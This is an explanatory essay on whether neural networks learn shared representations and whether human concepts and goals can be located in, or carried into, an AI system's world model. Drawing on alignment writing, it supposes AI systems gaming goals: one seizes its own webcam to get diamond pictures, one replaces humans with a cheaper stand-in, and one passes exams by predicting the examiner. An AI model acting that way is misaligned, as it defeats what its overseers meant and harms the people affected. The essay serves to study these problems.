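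Lopez-Paz considers the objection that a network with enough data would be trained on every correlation in every environment and need no special principle. The reply is that the world keeps producing new environments. The orbit experiments support this reply. Their 10 million solar systems supplied a lot of data but only one kind of problem, predicting where the planet will be next, which can be solved with an ellipse as well as with a force. Fu and colleagues used far less data but more varied systems, and each new system ruled out terms that had fit the earlier ones only by coincidence.

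### Built-in preferences and the size of the experiments

Variety narrowed the choice, but so did restrictions on the networks. Fu and colleagues' networks could use only terms built from a single function, and Liu and colleagues found Newton's force by restricting what the network could see. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) measures how much such guidance can reduce prediction errors. Its baseline network learned to predict a pendulum's motion from images, and over 400 steps its typical error in the angle was about 50 degrees. Adding a component that had learned the mechanics from labelled examples reduced this to about 13 degrees. For a pendulum with friction, the error fell from about 65 degrees to less than 3.

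Learners that only have to act successfully may need even less of a theory. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied networks that control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum or a pole balanced on a cart. Some did their tasks well from camera images even though their internal forecasts went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts of one network that choose actions and estimate rewards, and planned with its forecasts alone, its performance on the pendulum and the cart dropped sharply, because those parts had been compensating for a poor model of the machine.

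Accurate prediction was thus compatible with more than one theory in these experiments, and which one a network learned depended largely on the variety of the data and the researchers' design choices. It is uncertain how far this applies to larger systems. Most of Fu and colleagues' systems have a single moving object that needs only one coordinate, and most of their networks have four layers of 20 units. Their early tests suggest that bigger networks agree more. Vafa and colleagues' transformer is about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In every case the researchers already knew the right law and were looking for it. Repeating the orbit experiment with a large language model would not be a clean test, because Newton's law appears many times in the model's training text and the model could state it without having found it in the orbits.

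## Do networks trained on images and text agree on categories or only on similarities?

Researchers could check the orbit networks against Newton's law. They have no such law for photographs or sentences, so they compare networks trained on such data with one another. Each network turns an input into a vector, a list of often hundreds of numbers. Researchers compare how similar the inputs' vectors are within each network, rather than the numbers themselves, because nothing makes the fifth number in one network's vectors correspond to the fifth number in another's.

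### What the scores compare

Suppose two networks each represent three pictures by two numbers.

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Wolf | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.28, 0.96) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

A common way to measure the similarity of two vectors is to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the products. In network A, the similarity of dog and wolf is 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96. Calculating this for every pair of vectors gives a similarity matrix.

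| | Dog | Wolf | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Wolf | 0.96 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Car | 0 | 0.28 | 1 |

Network B's vectors are network A's rotated by 90 degrees, so none of them match, but the two networks have identical matrices. A score based on the matrix therefore compares only relations between inputs. Newman's objection to bare structure does not apply to this score, because both networks received the same labelled pictures.

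This research often uses two scores. Neighbour overlap is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the sizes of all the similarities between inputs at once, and equals 1 if the two networks' similarity matrices are proportional after an adjustment for averages.

Neither score measures whether learners agree on categories. Suppose two learners both represent a large red block as (1, 1), a small red one as (1, −1), a large blue one as (−1, 1) and a small blue one as (−1, −1). One learner groups the blocks by the first number, which tracks colour, and the other by the second, which tracks size. The learners have identical similarity matrices but draw the boundary between categories in different places. If the inputs fell into tight, well-separated clusters, most learners would probably put their boundaries in the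 gaps, but the scores don't measure whether they do.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjecture that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. The training data are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to be recovering the world that casts them. Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, citing Putnam as well as Hardin and Rosenberg.

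Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those able to solve more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They then compared vision networks with language networks, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language network was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched a vision network's nearest neighbours among the pictures. The highest overlap was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

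Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because each new task narrows the choice of representation, as each new system did for the physics-trained networks. They also prove convergence for an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and one description, and a network learns from which observations occur close together in time. For a certain family of training methods, the best similarity between two observations is, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance would predict. If rain and umbrellas occur together 20 times as often as chance would predict, so do their pictures and their descriptions, and both networks arrive at a similarity of log 20.

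The proof assumes a one-to-one match between pictures and descriptions, which real data lack. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. They suggest that the amount of information shared by two kinds of data limits how far networks trained on them can converge.

### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One reason is that they use longer vectors. A formula in *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an average CKA (a common similarity score) of 0.5 for two unrelated networks that each spread 1,001 inputs evenly over 500 directions. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level, for ten neighbours among the same inputs, is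 0.01 whatever the length of the vectors. The other reason is that larger networks have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768 pairs, any of which could score high by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the best score after each shuffle. They set the threshold at the score that only one shuffle in twenty exceeds. If the real score is s and the threshold is c, the corrected score is (s − c) / (1 − c), or zero if s is below c. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

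They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language network, using 1,024 captioned pictures, and measured how strongly each score rose with the language network's ability.

| Score | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (how well one set of vectors fits the other after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

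The networks increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that agreed on every distance would also agree on neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, so their result weakens the evidence for global convergence but does not rule it out.

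### Local or global, coarse or fine

The correction may have hidden some global agreement. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold is set by the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which need not be the pair that matches best. In some families of networks, this threshold rises with size at least as fast as the score does. In one family of three language networks, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they tested, so global convergence remains an open question. The neighbour trend is also somewhat uncertain, because omitting a routine step that limits extreme values reversed it in one family, from 0.84 to −0.92.

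You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that earlier comparisons confused two differences between neighbour overlap and CKA. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore devised a global score that ignores exact distances. For each network, it joins all the inputs into a tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. This score rose with ability even after Gröger's correction, but the trend flattened when shared links also had to have similar lengths. However, such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88 per cent of those the trees share. The score therefore still mostly measures local agreement.

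Neighbour overlap is a harder test when the collection of inputs is larger. The nearest neighbour of a car among 1,024 pictures may be only vaguely like it. With millions of inputs, a vision network may pick out a car in the same pose, while a language network picks out a caption that names the same model of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the collection to 15 million and found that overlap between vision and language networks among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but two vision networks or two language networks had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections. The agreement between vision and language stayed stable when the comparison used the nearest 1 per cent of inputs instead of the nearest ten.

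They concluded that the two kinds of network agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Part of their evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories. They gave language networks detailed captions of the photographs, averaged the vectors in each category, and compared how far apart the categories were. The rank correlation was 0.79 between vision and language networks, and 0.94 between the two least similar vision networks. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but only up to about 250 words, so missing detail does not explain all of it.

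People supplied the categories in this experiment, so the result shows that both kinds of network arrange human categories in similar ways, for instance by putting wolves nearer to dogs than to cars. It does not show that either network would have drawn the line between dogs and wolves where people do. The split between coarse agreement and fine disagreement is also less clear than the conclusion suggests. Within a category, vision and language networks agreed 77 to 85 per cent as well as vision networks did with one another, but only 51 to 58 per cent as well on the ordering of all the photographs.

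### Translating without a dictionary

Similarities alone can sometimes show which vector belongs to which input. If we removed the labels from network B's three vectors, we could still tell that the two with a similarity of 0.96 are the dog and the wolf, and that the wolf is the one with a similarity of 0.28 to the third vector. We could not do this for the four blocks, because exchanging colour and size leaves their similarity matrix unchanged.

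Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used this idea to translate between networks that turn passages of text into vectors. Their program, vec2vec, received a million vectors from each of two networks. The two sets were made from different passages, and nothing indicated which vectors had similar meanings. The translation it learned had to produce vectors that another network, trained to detect translations, could not distinguish from genuine ones. It also had to recover the original when a vector was translated there and back, and to preserve the similarities between passages.

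Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec by translating a passage's vector and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine vectors belonged to the same passage. They tried 20 combinations of source and target network. In six, the networks were so alike that the test succeeded almost every time without translation. In the other 14, the test almost always failed without translation, but succeeded 82 to 100 per cent of the time with vec2vec.

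The passages came from search queries and Wikipedia. On medical records, the success rate fell to 8 per cent for one of these 14 combinations and 1 per cent for another. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. They claim only that translation is possible between networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, which excludes translation between pictures and text. Guy Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same task, which suggests that the spaces differ in fairly simple ways.

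A translation between networks is more convincing if the second network can use the result. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tested this with networks that predict how an environment will change. For several pairs of good networks, a simple mapping from one network's vectors to the other's preserved the ability to plan, although the networks' designs limited how well it worked. These experiments support a structural realist's view of learning, because relations were enough to transfer useful information between networks. But two learners could still sort the four blocks differently, even with a perfect translation between them.

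### When learners have to share structure

Shi and colleagues prove that two learners can agree completely on the order of similarities while disagreeing about distances. They compare two training methods that learn which inputs occur together, applied to unlimited data from the same idealised world. If one method gives a squared distance D between two inputs, the other gives 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a training setting. With t = ½, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The order of distances doesn't change, so each input keeps the same neighbours, but CKA falls below 1.

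Networks trained by the same method can still produce different distances. In a simple network that Shi and colleagues analyse, the distances depend on the random starting weights, however much data the network receives. A common penalty on large weights removes this dependence. When they trained such networks without the penalty, none of 48 pairs agreed on distances at any finite sample size. With the penalty and enough data, the pairs agreed reliably.

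In real vision and language networks, such stretching accounted for only about 0.1% of the mismatch in distances, after allowing for a change of scale and an added constant. Most of the rest comes from disagreement about which inputs are more alike.

Machines that behave identically can have different internal structures. A machine that outputs 0 and 1 alternately needs only two internal states, but it could also cycle through four. Merging the four states in pairs recovers the two-state machine. However, Cifuentes proves in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* that for some simple behaviours, different machines have structures that cannot be matched even approximately. Structures do converge for the smallest machines of a linear kind, whose states are vectors, because a small change in behaviour then changes the structure only slightly. A similar result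 holds, under mild conditions, for machines whose next state is fixed by the current state, input and output. Good prediction therefore guarantees shared structure only when there is also some restriction on how a learner achieves it. It is an assumption that trained networks contain machines of either kind, although experiments have found signs of the second.

### What a shared vector is about

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similar structure does not determine what a representation is about. Their argument uses a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a network has an internal state that activates when it receives a picture of a dog, and sometimes when it receives a picture of a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it could correctly represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light. Two networks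 with this state, responding to the same pictures, would get a perfect similarity score on either reading.

One answer is that a state's content depends on what the rest of the system uses it for. If a network uses a state to decide when to output the word "dog", and training corrects it when the animal is a horse, there is a reason to call "dog" a mistake in that case. This also distinguishes the learner that sorts blocks by colour from the one that sorts them by size, although their vectors are identical. Landau and Keren therefore want researchers to trace how a network uses its representations, as others did by overwriting a network's representation of a pendulum's energy.

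Their objection is strong against the claim that convergence reveals the structure of reality, a claim they connect with convergent realism. It is much less effective against a weaker reading of the Platonic hypothesis, which they acknowledge, on which networks share only a statistical model of whatever produced their data. They also cite Gröger's correction as support, but it concerns chance resemblance between two networks, not what either network's states represent.

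### Shared world or shared data?

People produced nearly all the data in these experiments. They chose what to photograph, usually things of roughly human size that interested them, and wrote captions about what they thought mattered. Two networks might therefore agree because both learned what people tend to photograph and write about. Koepke and colleagues say one would expect broad agreement "from overlapping internet data". Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, since researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do.

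Greater agreement between more capable networks is consistent with both explanations, because a better network should capture more of the world's structure and more of the human patterns in its data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the networks and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because representations also depend on the input data. It adds that there is still no consensus on what the representations are converging to. The physics-trained networks were not trained on human text or photographs, but researchers still chose their inputs and the systems they learned from.

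Colour provides some of the better evidence that the world contributes to the agreement between networks. Huh and colleagues worked out similarities between colours from how often they occur near each other in photographs, and compared them with similarities from language networks. Both roughly matched the similarities people perceive. Although people took the photographs, they did not choose the colour of the sky or of leaves. The agreement is still only about similarities, and people who agree on which shades look alike can divide them into different categories. Vietnamese, for example, has a single common word, *xanh*, for both blue and green.

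## If AI systems share only structure with us, can human concepts be found in them?

A mismatch such as the one between *xanh* and "green" rarely causes trouble between people, because they can point at the thing they mean. The mismatch could matter more if an AI system had to act on an instruction when nobody was checking. Alignment researchers who hope the natural abstraction hypothesis is true therefore care about particular human concepts. If a capable system has the concept of a healthy patient, for example, people could look for it in the system's internal model to check its reasoning, and could use it to state a goal. Wentworth told AXRP that the hypothesis, if true, gives a lot of hope for understanding systems in this way.

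To find a human concept in an AI system, people need the system's model to contain the concept, or something from which they can calculate it, and they need to be able to locate it there. The concept must also keep matching what people mean in unfamiliar situations. Two models can be similar overall without meeting any of these conditions.

*The Pointers Problem* notes that people mostly value things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. They also want others to be happy, not just to look happy. Goals would be simpler to state in terms of sensor readings, which would need no translation, but a system could meet such a goal without providing what people value. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example of a system whose goal is to receive pictures of diamonds. It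 could achieve this by taking control of its own webcam.

### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, wrote in 2022 that an AI system does not think in human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth suggests that this belief explains most of the difference between Yudkowsky's expectations about AI and his own.

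Wentworth expects someone to build systems that pursue goals far more capably than people can. He argues that if human concepts have no faithful translation into such a system's model, or only one too long for anyone to instil accurately, the system cannot follow instructions reliably, because it cannot represent what the words mean. Even if it aimed to keep humans around, it would use its own version of "human", and might replace people with something that fits that version and takes fewer resources. Wentworth thinks a 99 per cent probability of doom would be reasonable in such a world. He gives Yudkowsky about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically right. If most human concepts do have faithful and fairly short translations, he thinks the technical approaches to alignment are possible again.

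Yudkowsky's reply to the post was less sweeping than his earlier statement. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system, since such thoughts help predict the natural world. He expects a poorer match for concepts of what one can do with things. He thinks reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that has them, will differ most. For example, a system that has nothing like effort may have no category for "easy to understand", and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, which is roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it.

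One reader answered that what a species values is a fact about that species, so an outsider could learn it without thinking the way that species does. This is a good reason to expect that a system could predict human values, but a weaker reason to expect it to plan in terms of them.

Yudkowsky also doubts that training can reliably direct a system towards an intended goal, even if the system has the right concept, and he guesses that more of the disagreement lies there. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect current training methods to do this either. They clearly still disagreed about whether concepts such as human values would translate.

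### Three ways a translation could turn out

If a system has the same categories as people, a word and a few examples are enough to identify a concept. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to passing on a small seed, which grows into the intended concept because both learners live in the same world. Anyone who had checked that a system's category matched "dog" could then use that category directly in a goal.

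The two models might instead share only a pattern of relations that people can match in only one way, like the unlabelled vectors for dog, wolf and car. A correct translation then exists, but someone has to find it, and it may be very long. If people draw a boundary where the system has none, the translation must supply it. Anyone who checked the system's reasoning through a faulty translation would misread it. For natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that a translation exists. *The Plan*, a 2025 update on Wentworth's research, suggests that natural latents are arguably the only rigorous start on the problem so far, so most human concepts have no such guarantee.

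In the worst case, several translations between an AI system's model and our concepts fit equally well. Suppose a system controls the traffic lights at a crossroads where two roads carry equal traffic. In its model, the queue on each road grows while that road's light is red and shrinks while it is green, and one light is green whenever the other is red. The city wants the system to keep the hospital road clear. Swapping the two roads leaves every relation in the model unchanged, so we cannot tell from its structure which road leads to the hospital. Under one translation the system does what the city wants, and under the other it holds up the ambulances. More data about queues would not settle which translation is right, but a single photograph of the hospital road would, because it would link one of the roads in the model to something outside its structure.

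Perfect symmetry is unlikely in a model of the whole world, because most things are related to many others. The program vec2vec, which translates between text networks without using matched examples, could not have succeeded if their structure had been highly symmetrical. But even when the symmetry is imperfect, two translations may fit about equally well, within the errors of the data, and then we can only guess which is correct.

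### Carrying a goal into a new model

A single system can face the same problem when it learns a better model of the world, because its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is a system that uses classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. If the goal is defined by the movement of atoms, and the system's new quantum model has no clearly defined atoms, the system has to translate the goal before it can plan.

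De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of states, which the system does not observe directly. At each step the system acts, the state changes, and the system receives a signal that depends on the new state. For each action, a table T gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each signal in each state. The goal assigns a number, called a utility, to each state of the old model. De Blanc translates it like this:

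1. Look for a translation φ that gives each new state a probability of being each of the old ones, and a translation ψ in the opposite direction.
2. Test the translations on actions. Translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate the result back. It should match the new model's own prediction. Do the same starting from the old model.
3. Test them on signals. A state and its translation should produce the same signals with the same probabilities.
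4. Adjust φ and ψ to make the total mismatch as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it translates into, weighted by their probabilities.

If 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one, the total mismatch is

Σ [D(T₁, ψT₀φ) + D(T₀, φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁, A₀φ) + D(A₀, A₁ψ).

The sum is over the actions, and ψT₀φ means applying φ, then T₀, then ψ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second table approximates the first and is zero if they are identical.

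In de Blanc's example, a system models its world as a corridor with four places. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them step by step. Because it could get stuck on a mediocre answer, he ran it ten times and kept the best result.

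| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Only the fifth place translates into the old right end, so it has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. The system should therefore go to the right end, as most people would expect.

This case is easy because the system receives a signal that occurs only at the right end and could have reached its goal just by seeking that signal. Suppose its goal had been to stand in the third of the four places. The same translation would give the fourth of the five places a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the system would stand one step from the right end. But whoever set the goal might have meant two steps from the left end, and nothing in either model would show which they meant.

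The method also relies on the old and new models having the same signals and actions, which determine how the two models line up. If the system could only step in a random direction and see whether it was at an end, a translation that reversed the corridor would fit just as well, and the goal might be assigned to the left end. The assumption is reasonable when one system updates its own model. But people and AI systems have different senses and different ways of acting, and de Blanc leaves open what to do when the signals or actions change.

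De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method does not handle continuous quantities or time steps of different lengths. It also produces a translation even if some of the old model's terms correspond to nothing, although a large mismatch might serve as a warning. De Blanc expects the old and new models to resemble each other because both are models of the same reality. Structural realists make much the same assumption about successive theories, and it fails in the same cases. For example, the closest match in Dirac's theory to Sommerfeld's orbits is not an orbit.

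### Kept, split or dropped

The history of science suggests that a term in a goal can survive a change of theory, as "temperature" did. A system told in 1800 to keep a room at 20 degrees could have carried on unchanged after physicists gave up the caloric theory of heat, because the old and new theories agree about thermometer readings.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that warmth does not exist, or keep valuing it under its new description. The article recommends the second option, but admits that someone who stopped caring about warmth would be equally consistent. An AI system would therefore need a reason beyond consistency to keep a goal that its designers had stated in outdated terms.

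Physicists kept the word "mass" but reinterpreted it. In Newton's physics, the inertia of a box of particles, or its resistance to acceleration, depends only on the sum of the particles' own masses. In relativity, the particles' motion adds to the box's inertia. At everyday speeds the difference is too small to notice, so ordinary tests would not show which quantity an AI system meant by "mass". But a system trying to maximise the mass of the particles in the box could accelerate them to nine tenths of the speed of light, which would more than double their contribution to the box's inertia without increasing the sum of their own masses.

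Chemists abandoned phlogiston, at least as a substance. Losing phlogiston corresponds to giving up electrons, so the goal of making metals lose it has a clear successor, while the goal of collecting as much of it as possible does not.

A badly designed system might respond very strangely to losing a term. Arbital describes one built to make as much diamond (carbon atoms each bonded to four others) as possible, which can consider only theories in which atoms are fundamental. When experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, the simplest theory available to it is that a giant computer made of fundamental atoms is simulating the results. It would then try to make more diamond outside the supposed simulation, and diamonds as we know them would no longer count towards its goal.

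The example is deliberately unrealistic, and a commenter on the page objects that the difficulty comes from writing the goal into the system's first model. If the system had learned from experience what "diamond" means, its idea of what the word refers to should change along with its physics. This objection resembles the causal theory of reference that Hardin and Rosenberg used to rescue the ether, and it has a similar weakness. If "diamond" means whatever causes pictures of diamonds, it could also refer to a convincing fake.

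Even a sensible translation can involve a decision about values. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original goal does not settle whether it counts as carbon. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of particular brain parts and abilities is also deciding how much chimpanzees matter.

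### Are everyday concepts safer?

Laudan's cases, such as phlogiston, are mainly things that nobody could observe. Most of the things people care about are more like dogs and trees, which people still recognise much as the ancient Greeks did. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes this contrast and concludes that AI systems will probably share our everyday concepts. There may be no better way to identify dogs reliably than by the features people use. The essay does expect alien concepts in physics and mathematics, and also in specialised activities, where a system might invent categories for its own purposes, as people invented the pawn for chess.

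The contrast between observable and unobservable things is imperfect even for Laudan's list, which includes catastrophist geology and its worldwide flood, an event people could have watched. Scientists also regroup things that anyone can see, so being observable protects our belief in a thing better than it protects the boundaries of its category. Whales, for example, were once classified as fish and are now classified as mammals. Wentworth told AXRP that they lie at the edge of both groups. Biologists can now trace ancestry through genes, so they find it more useful for most purposes to group whales with mammals, though "fish" is still the better guide to the shape of a whale's body. Nobody stopped believing in whales, but a system told to protect fish would have needed to know whether whales counted.

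Much of what people value is not observable. Philosophers count a tree as observable, even though the brain has to infer it from patterns of light, but another person's happiness, consent and honest intentions are not observable in this sense. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that talk of beliefs and desires belongs to a theory that neuroscience might one day replace, as chemists replaced the phlogiston theory. Most philosophers disagree, but they can't rule out that possibility by saying that beliefs and desires are observable. The argument from Laudan's cases therefore does not cover the concepts that people would most want an AI system to share.

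It also compares only theories that people have held. Lavoisier and Einstein overturned earlier theories, but they had the same senses and needs as their predecessors and still lived among dogs. That they kept the concept of a dog does not show that a very different learner would acquire it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* avoids this problem by considering only systems that can already pick out dogs. Yudkowsky compares different learners instead of successive theories, and his example of something that an AI system might well represent as we do is the electron, which is unobservable.

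### Reasons to expect shared concepts

Human language is good evidence that people, at least, share many concepts before they share words. Wentworth points out that a baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. The number of possible pictures made of a million black or white dots has about 301,000 digits. A learner that considered every possible way of sorting those pictures into apples and non-apples would need to be told the answer for every picture. The baby must therefore start with very few candidates for what the word means, and they must include the one its parents have in mind. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* adds that groups on different continents, with different languages and customs, form concepts for the same stable regularities.

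Babies and their parents have similar brains, so this does not show that other learners would have the same candidates. But Wentworth and Lorell note that neural networks also seem to contain many concepts people can recognise, and that researchers have successfully merged parts of different networks. It is still unclear how far this depends on training data that people produced.

AI systems also have to deal with people. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that a system that predicts human behaviour efficiently will probably represent human values, because they help to explain what people do. Even values that people profess but don't live up to would be worth representing, since they influence what people say and try to do. Another commenter argued that a system with no grasp of human concepts could not learn from human science, so it would have to repeat decades or centuries of experiments,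 and people could switch it off in the meantime. A system that could understand our physics books could probably understand our values too. This last argument is strong against the extreme case in which nothing translates, but not against the possibility that a system understands physics and gets human values slightly wrong.

### Reasons to expect divergence

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, accepts that learners often arrive at similar concepts and compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast and efficiently. Squid are also ocean predators, but they have no backbone and look quite different. Similarly, learners may share concepts only if they have similar data, designs and goals.

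The essay's main evidence concerns apples, which are easily observable. Image classifiers and people usually agree about which photographs show apples. Yet a change that a person barely notices can make a classifier confidently label a photograph of an apple as a toaster. Researchers greatly reduced this problem by training classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once. An attack had to turn an elephant green and add spikes to make one of these classifiers label it a dinosaur, and those changes also make it look more like a dinosaur to people. The human-like concept therefore depended on the classifier's design as well as the photographs.

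The essay raises the same worry about the concept of good. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, a model Anthropic released in 2024, acquired a general and perhaps natural version of it. If this version matches ours only in ordinary cases, a system that tried hard to maximise good could end up in the cases where the two differ, as the system that maximised mass did. People might not notice the difference beforehand, because ordinary cases are the easiest to test. The essay leaves open whether the match is this fragile. One reader suggests that human moral instincts are adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, so intelligent aliens that lived like ants might not share our idea of good.

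### Predicting a concept without using it

An anthropologist can learn which foods a community considers unclean, and predict its judgements perfectly, without following its rules herself. An AI system could know what people mean by "good" in the same way. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* therefore says that a system that pursues human values must build its own goals from human concepts, rather than just track "quoted human concepts".

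Wentworth's extreme example is a system that simulates the whole world as quantum fields. The simulation includes people, so the system can predict what they will say. It could pass an exam by predicting which answers the examiner would mark correct, without using the concepts in the questions. One reader asked why this would matter if the system could always work out what people would accept. Another replied that its predictions are reliable as long as there is a real person to predict. When nobody is present to judge, the system has to rely on some internal substitute for human judgement, which people have tested only when they were present.

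Nobody could run such a simulation, and a system with limited computing power would benefit from using simpler summaries, perhaps including human concepts. But a much simpler system can also represent something without using it, as Liao and Cao found with their pendulum network. A language model might similarly contain an accurate representation of what people value that doesn't affect its behavior.
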